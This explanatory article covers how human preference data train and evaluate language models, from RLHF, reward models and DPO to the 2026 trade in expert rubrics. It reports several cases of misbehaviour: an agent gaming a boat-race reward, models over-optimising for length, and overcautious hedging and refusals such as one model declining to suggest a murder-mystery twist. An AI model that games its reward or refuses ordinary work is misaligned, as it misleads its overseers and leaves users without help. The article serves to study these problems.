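# Human feedback and preference data in AI training and evaluation: why they are needed, how reliable they are, and whether AI can replace them

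## What is human feedback, and how does it get into an AI system?

Human feedback is any judgement by a person on an AI output that developers use to train or test a system. It may be a choice between two answers, a rating, a correction, a written criterion or a click on a thumbs-up button. Preference data are records of which of two or more outputs a person chose, or how highly the person rated each. Annotators are the crowd workers or paid experts who give feedback for a dataset. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train the models on ordinary text and then add human feedback. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

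### What a model can do before anyone gives it feedback

The first stage is pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, mostly from the internet. They adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

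A pretrained model continues text, and the continuation often doesn't answer the question. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (2026), gives the example of a model that might follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. A stronger pretrained model can give the right answer and still not be useful, because it keeps going. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, calendar entries and a search query about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a Llama 3.1 model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

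OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed the failings of GPT-3, the company's main model at the time, partly to its training goal, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to safely do the task a user wants. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well produce more phrases of the same sort instead of explaining it. Making the model larger does not fix this, because a larger model trained on the same goal is better at predicting web pages. Developers needed another signal of what a good answer is, and they got it from people.

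### The kinds of feedback

The moon-landing prompt can serve to show what each kind of feedback looks like.

| Kind of feedback | What the person supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A good answer, written from scratch | An annotator writes five short sentences about two people who flew to the Moon and walked on it |
| Pairwise choice | The better of two outputs | An annotator picks answer B, because answer A uses the phrase "lunar orbit" |
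| Rating | A score for a single output | An annotator gives answer B 6 out of 7 |
| Correction | An edit or a written criticism | An annotator changes "1968" to "1969" |
| Rubric | A list of criteria, usually with weights | A teacher writes: "gives the right year, 2 points; uses only words a six-year-old knows, 5 points" |
| User signal | A thumb, a click or other behaviour | A parent presses thumbs-up under the answer |

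In a demonstration, the annotator shows how to do a task instead of judging something. Developers still usually count demonstrations as human feedback, and they collect them from the same workforce as the judgments.

Pairwise choices became the standard data for RLHF, mainly because comparing two answers is easier than writing one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to produce, and that qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct answer for a model to copy. A person who could not write a decent poem can still say which of two is better. A choice also marks one answer as something to avoid, which a demonstration does not do.

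The format of the question affects the feedback annotators give. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, compares a five-point scale, which lets annotators rate two answers as about equal, with the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which has no midpoint and so forces a preference. Most developers then reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference. They tend to keep ratings of single answers as side information. OpenAI's annotators, for instance, scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output made up facts or gave harmful advice.

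Rubrics came into use in training later. By 2026, when *JudgmentBench* compared them with pairwise preferences, the two had become the dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers no program can check.

Users also provide feedback, sometimes unintentionally. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and recorded their choice, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but most people don't use the buttons. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tested whether users' behaviour could reveal their preferences instead. The study recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding this data raised a model's accuracy in predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. The participants were few and paid, so it is unclear how well the method would work with ordinary users,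 who may not agree to eye tracking by webcam.

### RLHF, step by step

Later researchers treat the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) as the standard. The team turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, with the help of about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some their own. Training on these demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning. It uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but all the text now consists of requests followed by good answers, so the model learns the format of answering. The next stage uses preferences and has three steps.

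**Collecting comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A single ranking gives many pairwise comparisons, six from four answers and 36 from nine. The annotators' written instructions were to work out what the user had meant and to consider whether an answer was truthful or harmful.

A single comparison reveals little about why a person preferred one answer to another. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many different models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that it is wise to check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more careful, but we can't tell from the data which of these differences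 led to the choice.

A reward model is trained to predict which output people would prefer. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that produces one number. The model takes a prompt and an answer as input, and the number is the answer's score.

No annotator ever supplied such a number, so the scores have to be inferred from the choices. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

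$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any difference $z$ into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose answer A scores 2.1 and answer B scores 1.0. The gap is 1.1, $e^{-1.1}$ is about 0.33, and $1/1.33$ is about 0.75, so the formula predicts that people choose A about 75% of the time. The prediction is 50% with no gap and 90% with a gap of 2.2. Scores of 102.1 and 101.0 would also give 75%, because the formula uses only the difference. A single score is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen zero point. OpenAI set one by shifting all scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero.

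Fitting the reward model means finding parameters under which the choices that people actually made come out as probable. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer the person chose (the winner) and $y_l$ for the one the person rejected (the loser). The term $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the score the reward model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and the logarithm is natural. If the winner's score is 1.1 higher than the loser's, the loss is 0.29. If it is 1.1 lower, the loss is 1.39, and the adjustment to the parameters is three times as strong. Developers average the loss over the whole dataset and lower it by many small adjustments.

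Under this formula, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how often people choose one over the other. If 100 people compare the same two answers and 75 choose A, the loss for that pair is lowest when A scores 1.1 higher than B. That gap is the same whether all 100 people had a mild, wavering preference for A or 75 firmly preferred A and 25 firmly preferred B, so the reward model can't distinguish the two cases.

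A reward model's predictions are also fairly rough. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Random guessing would get 50%. Some of the errors are unavoidable because the annotators did not always agree with each other.

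**Training the model against the reward model.** In the last step, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. The step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. This makes the method affordable, since a fixed set of human choices can be used to score any number of new answers. It is also the method's weak point, because the model learns to produce answers that are scored highly by a predictor of people's choices rather than by people themselves.

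Left to itself, the training would drive the score up by whatever means worked, including odd outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. The result is over-optimisation: the score keeps rising after people's actual approval has begun to fall. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The goal is to find the model $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

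$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts $x$ and over the answers $y$ that the model in training gives to them. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The developers choose the number $\beta$, which sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model has 0.23 points subtracted from its reward. A larger $\beta$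 keeps the model closer to the reference model, and a smaller one lets it change more to increase its reward.

For the final version of InstructGPT, OpenAI added another term to the training objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Without it, RLHF had made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers, fitting a new reward model to them and training the model again.

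### Learning from the same choices without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the last two steps with one. It rests on a piece of algebra, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out in order. The penalised objective above has an exact solution: the best possible model takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this gives the score in terms of the probabilities. An answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, plus a quantity that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the shared quantity cancels, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

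$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Lowering this loss increases the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with each measured against its starting value. The reference model in the formula serves the same purpose as the drift penalty.

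*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method of that name (DPO), found that it performed as well as existing RLHF algorithms or better, with almost no tuning. The paper did not establish how well a model trained this way handles prompts unlike those in its data, compared with one trained using an explicit reward model. DPO spread quickly among developers of open models once they found the right settings, and it now has many variants. One of them, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, learns from single answers marked good or bad, which suits thumbs-up data, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes. Reinforcement learning is still used, however. The RLHF Book describes it as far harder to set up but more effective in practice, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

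Both methods are now part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Preference tuning shares this stage with supervised fine-tuning and with training on verifiable rewards, which are signals from automatic checks such as a unit test or a known answer. In 2022, OpenAI's whole procedure used less than 2% as much computing power and data as pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning of all kinds would use 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power by the end of 2026, compared with 7% for pretraining.

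### Testing and ranking finished models

People's choices are also used to evaluate models. The procedure is nearly the same as for collecting training data. Two models answer the same prompt, a person picks the better answer, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Ouyang and colleagues made this their main measure. They took prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training and counted how often annotators preferred each model's answer to one from a fixed baseline. For the baseline, they chose a 175-billion-parameter model whose only fine-tuning was supervised, because it performed near the middle of the group.

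To compare more than a few models, evaluators again use the Bradley–Terry formula, this time for the purpose its inventors intended. They give a score to each model instead of each answer, and a gap of 1.1 between two models means that people prefer the higher-scoring model's answers about three times in four. Public leaderboards build their rankings from votes of this kind. Liu and colleagues stress that training and evaluation share this structure, so the same statistical questions about noisy or divided judges arise in both.

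If the same people supply the training data and judge the finished model, the model may do well with them and with nobody else. OpenAI therefore had a second group, who had supplied no training data, repeat the comparisons, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. For potentially harmful requests, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues described the latter as what they really cared about.

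## Why did AI developers come to need human feedback?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever the system does. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a reward function for much of what people want machines to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward function would have to calculate how good the scrambled egg was from the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how, although anyone could judge the egg by looking at it.

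Developers turned to human feedback largely because people can judge many things that they can neither define nor demonstrate. People recognise a good summary or a helpful answer when they read it, but they can't define either precisely enough for a program to apply the definition. Demonstrations help only with things people can do themselves, and nobody can show a robot with many joints and an inhuman body how to move.

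### What happens when the written goal is wrong

Developers often settle for a rule that roughly matches what they want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how this went wrong in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI used the points as the reward for an agent (a program that learns by acting), assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race.

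The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It circled there, timing its turns to knock them over as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

Circling was a better strategy than racing under the rule that OpenAI had chosen. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, connected the case to the common practice of rewarding steps on the way to a goal. Developers do this to make the goal easier to learn, but the extra rewards can change which strategy is best.

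OpenAI could have closed this loophole by counting each target once, but developers have to think of a loophole before they can close it. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* gives a mathematical reason to expect more of them. A substitute reward is unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. Over the full range of possible behaviours, including randomised ones, a substitute that ranks behaviours differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards gives every behaviour the same score, which makes that reward useless for training. This restriction doesn't always apply when the agent has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from. The theorem also doesn't show whether training will find a given loophole or how much harm it would do.

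OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

### Three experiments

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested human feedback on goals that had no score. The best-known was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one closer to a backflip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train the robot, while the person kept comparing new clips. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, Hopper could repeatedly do a backflip and land upright. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences*. The robot trained with that reward also did a backflip, but less elegantly.

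The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves and had no score to measure the result. For a stricter test, they used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that had scores, but hid the scores from the agent. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the actual score.

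The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained the same way on the game's real score. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns points, whereas the contractors gave credit for getting close to overtaking.

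Researchers had already trained systems on people's ratings, but Christiano and colleagues made the method cheap enough for large systems, because people judged less than 1% of what the agent did and the reward model scored the rest. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. But people had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the team collected them only at the start, some agents in Pong learned how to avoid losing points but not how to score, and played endless rallies.

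OpenAI next applied the method to summaries. Developers usually trained summarising models to imitate human-written summaries and scored them with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) argued that both were poor substitutes for quality. Imitation training does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it teaches a model to copy bad examples along with good ones. Several earlier studies had reported that ROUGE scores match people's judgements poorly.

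The team took about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, and first trained models to imitate those summaries. It then collected about 65,000 comparisons from paid annotators and used them for RLHF. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the post writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate, the figure was 43%, so it still fell short of the summaries it had learned from.

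Some of the gain came from length. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and that the models came to write the longest ones the rules allowed. Between two 6.7-billion-parameter models, length accounted for about a third of the feedback model's advantage over the imitation model. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the original writers' about 65% of the time. The feedback models' summaries of news articles were also almost as good as human-written ones, even though the models had not trained on news articles.

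InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. These figures reflect the combined effect of demonstrations and comparisons. Annotators preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added.

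The same study gives some of the best evidence that the hard-to-define tasks were the ones that mattered. The team also trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large public collections of language tasks, many of them chosen because a program can grade the answers. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Classification and question answering, which programs grade easily, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

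### Labelling outputs, setting the standard and accepting the result

Besides picking the better output, people in these experiments decided what counted as good and checked the results. Stiennon and colleagues defined their goal as summaries that were as good as possible in their own judgement, and hired annotators because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. They had learned from a 2019 project in which annotators thought highly of a model's summaries but the researchers thought them fairly poor. That project had plenty of human labels, but the annotators were applying a different standard from the researchers', and the researchers discovered the problem when they read the results.

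People therefore have three roles: they label individual outputs, set the standard for those outputs, and accept or reject the final result. The claim that human feedback is necessary means something different for each role.

Developers need people to label data only if no other source could supply choices as good as theirs. Christiano and colleagues tested a program that had access to the true reward and automatically picked the better clip. On most of the robotics tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful as an automatic one and equally useful. A program can therefore replace human labellers where someone has already written the goal down. Elsewhere, whether people are needed depends on how well another system can predict their choices, and the answer may change as AI improves.

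People also have to decide what a model should aim for. A better algorithm can't settle how much a model ought to hedge, for example, because that depends on what someone wants from it. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this excessive hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. They acknowledged that the model reflected their preferences as well as the annotators', because they had written the instructions and settled the difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers influenced it too, by supplying most of the prompts. People still choose the goal when scoring is automatic, as when somebody at OpenAI decided to use the points in the game CoastRunners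 as the reward.

Somebody therefore has to look at what a system does before accepting it for use. The boat scored well, and only someone watching could see that it never finished the race. Checking a system this way takes far fewer judgements than labelling, so cost is a weaker reason to give it up. The people checking must be able to recognise a bad result, and a subtle error in a long computer program is harder to spot than a burning boat.

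### Does pretraining already supply most of what feedback brings out?

In 2022 OpenAI suggested that its training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, a model might need very little feedback. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stronger version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

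"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a pretrained model needs only a few examples to become a good assistant. LLaMa, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on just 1,000 prompts with good answers, without comparisons, a reward model or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with leading products on 300 prompts. They judged its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. In a test on a smaller model, up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind brought no improvement. But adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training raised the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model to converse, so it could probably do so already.

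In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how tuning changes what a model writes. They had a tuned model write an answer and checked, at each token, what the untuned version would have written next given the same text so far. For Llama 2, the untuned model's first choice was the same token in 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among its top three in 92.2%. Most of the tokens that differed concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", while names and facts were mostly the same.

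The team then gave the untuned models a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three example answers. On a five-point scale, the largest Llama 2 model averaged 4.74 with this prompt, compared with 4.67 for Meta's RLHF version. GPT-4 gave most of the scores, and human choices agreed with the automatic ones in about 88% of sampled comparisons. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 4.33 with the prompt and 4.47 with RLHF, so the method depends on a strong pretrained model.

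These results are good evidence that a chatbot's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, but weaker evidence that what tuning adds is trivial. The share of tokens that tuning changes is a poor measure of its importance, since a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal. The token test also gave the untuned model the tuned model's opening words, even though the two differed most near the start of an answer. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis has no definition of "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that its supporters rely on different kinds of evidence: tuning on few examples, changing few parameters, or using a clever prompt.

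Both experiments still relied on human judgement. LIMA's 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were top answers that users had voted up by at least ten points. The researchers wrote 200 more answers themselves in a uniform style. They also chose by hand which version of the model to keep from training, because the usual automatic measure got worse as the answers got better. Lin and colleagues modelled their three sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they noted people find more appealing, and suggested that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from human feedback. Their prompt therefore drew indirectly on feedback that earlier annotators had given to another model.

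Zhou and colleagues also described LIMA as less robust than commercial models, and it gave safe answers to only 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It recommended an antihistamine to a user who planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog. Lin and colleagues said that tuning might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents. Developers now do much of that training with verifiable rewards, so the need for it isn't in itself an argument for human labels.

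Tuning can also make a model worse. Meta's RLHF model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the untuned model with the prompt was less prone to such refusals. The two studies make a strong case that developers need far fewer labels than they once thought, provided that people choose the examples carefully and check the results. People's role in setting the standard and accepting the result stays much the same.

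### Why people's choices don't fully reveal what they want

If an annotator always picks the longer of two summaries, the choices alone can't show why. The annotator may want more detail and be choosing well, or may want accuracy and mistake length for it. It is even possible, though absurd, that the annotator wants the worst summary and chooses wrongly every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person with three objects. The policy $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation, the reward function $R$ is what the person wants, and the planner $p$ is the process that turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases and errors. An explanation of someone's behaviour is a pair of $p$ and $R$ that fits it:

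$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy $\pi$ and reward function $R$, some planner makes this equation true, such as one that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. More observation can't help, because the observer is already assumed to know everything the person would ever do.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, can give a useless answer. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. One of the simplest explanations by this measure is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another is that the person wants exactly whatever they do, and so never makes a mistake.

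Simplicity can't even tell a set of wants from its opposite. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person who competently pursues a goal $R$ behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it, and the second description is barely longer than the first. The true explanation of a person's behavior is probably much longer than useless ones like these, because it has to include the size of every human bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the true explanation is longer but did not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language for measuring length.

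RLHF gets round the problem by assuming that people err in a particular way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the better output more often than not, and their mistakes are random and most common when two outputs are close in quality. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. These assumptions rule out the perverse explanations, but people also make systematic errors. If annotators consistently overrate length, the reward model learns that length is good, and a model trained on it writes longer answers, which is one way over-optimisation begins. Asking annotators about their own biases gives more evidence, but their answers are also human judgments that can be wrong. People have blind spots about their biases, and the order of the questions can change their answers.

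Armstrong and Mindermann still hoped that if a machine were given a few assumptions beyond simplicity, it could infer the rest from data. People must share such assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. A developer might decide, for instance, that choosing a longer summary over a more accurate one counts as a mistake. The developer could not learn that rule from the comparisons alone, however many they collected.

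## What human feedback do AI companies still collect in 2026?

AI developers still pay people to choose between outputs, and now also pay professionals to write tasks and marking criteria. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, workers on outside data platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection is the pairwise choice used in RLHF, and in adversarial testing people try to provoke a model into behaving badly.

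### What the developers disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers who release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) aims only for a "common minimal baseline".

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text and images used in training. Anthropic may also train on the chats of users who press a thumbs or feedback button or who otherwise allow it, and on data from its employees' use of internal models. The form requires only a single size range for all text, which for Opus 5 is more than 10 trillion tokens, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is preference data. The form also doesn't separate people's choices from those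 of AI models, although the system card shows that people make at least some of the choices.

Anthropic (2026) also lists user data among the training sources for three newer models, released in September and October. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it specifies feedback, bug reports and data that users agreed to share. It says the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include the same kinds of data.

OpenAI is vaguer about what its human trainers do. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of information, including information that "our users, human trainers, and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives nearly the same list and adds synthetic data, which AI models produce. This wording covers both picking the better of two answers and spending a day writing one.

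Google and Meta have also filed EU summaries, for Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark. Maynard, who built a dataset of the filings, counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers shortly before Anthropic filed its summary. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the Dublin research group AIAL, lists many models that need a summary but for which the group could find none, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6.

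Developers' purchases often reveal more than their filings. The largest developers buy human-made training data from several companies. The biggest such company in the news in 2026 was Mercor, of San Francisco, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta was also a customer until a security breach at Mercor in March 2026. The trade is growing in China too. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reported that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients. A Chinese rival to the American data company Surge AI is already valued at $1 billion with only $30 million in orders, according to Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

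### From picking answers to writing the test

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge, draws on interviews with more than 30 of the workers and describes how the work these companies sell has changed. By early 2025, people in the industry feared that progress was levelling off, because training on annotators' grades had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, since a computer can check whether code works. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to describe in detail what makes work in their field good.

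Much of the paid work has therefore moved from labelling individual outputs to writing the criteria for scoring them. When an annotator picks the better of two answers, the judgment covers only that pair, but a lawyer's rubric for a question about a contract can be used to score every answer a model gives to it. Developers can have an AI model apply the rubric and use the score as a reward in training. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens the job to designing the bar exam.

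Companies also still collect the older kind of feedback, ratings of chatbot responses. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former journalist called Katya (a pseudonym), moved from writing rubrics to rating conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate, much as OpenAI's contractors did in 2022.

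### One task, from brief to delivered data

Typically, a developer finds that its model is weak at something, such as chemistry or business analysis, and pays a data company to find people who are good at it. At Mercor, one such company, an AI interviewer questions applicants on camera about their CVs. Those who get an offer sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. They then join a codenamed project, where managers refer to the developer only as "the client".

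For business tasks, Mercor begins with what it calls world-building. A team of consultants or bankers role-plays a fictional company, using email accounts, calendars and chat apps set up for the purpose, and writes a hundred or more documents. The company might be a mining firm considering whether to enter the data-centre business. One worker described spending several 16-hour days producing this material.

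A second team receives the slide decks, meeting notes and financial forecasts and looks for a "stumper", a request that the model fails to complete when working in this simulated company. Some developers want only stumpers, since a model learns little from tasks it can already do. Stumpers are hard to find because models fail at unexpected tasks. A model may solve advanced physics problems and still recommend changing between train lines that don't connect.

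The person who finds a stumper then writes the rubric. In the mining example, one criterion might be that the answer uses the electricity price in the forecast, and another that it points out where the meeting notes contradict that price. Next, the same person writes a "golden output", an ideal answer that meets every criterion. On some projects, they also write a "reasoning trace", which sets out each step towards that answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. On Katya's first project, writing the prompt, answer and rubric took several hours.

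Other workers grade the rubric, and still others use it to grade the model's answers. When the data company has enough tasks, it delivers the batch and stops work while the developer trains on the data and checks the effect. The developer may then order more, ask for something slightly different, switch to another supplier or end the project. If the new instructions make each task take longer than the data company's price allowed for, the company cuts pay or presses people to work faster.

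### The companies that sell the work

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment site that matched engineers abroad with technology companies, and turned to training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Brendan Foody (2026), its chief executive, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* on 10 November 2026 that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, up from $10 billion in October 2025. He put the company's network at more than five million experts, though Mercor said in March 2026 that about 30,000 people were working each week.

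*The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026, in Chinese) summarises a report by The Information, a technology news outlet that obtained one of Mercor's financial documents. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. In June, its annualised revenue was $2 billion. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $2.3 million a day over the half-year. In November 2025 it paid them over $1.5 million a day, according to a press summary in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

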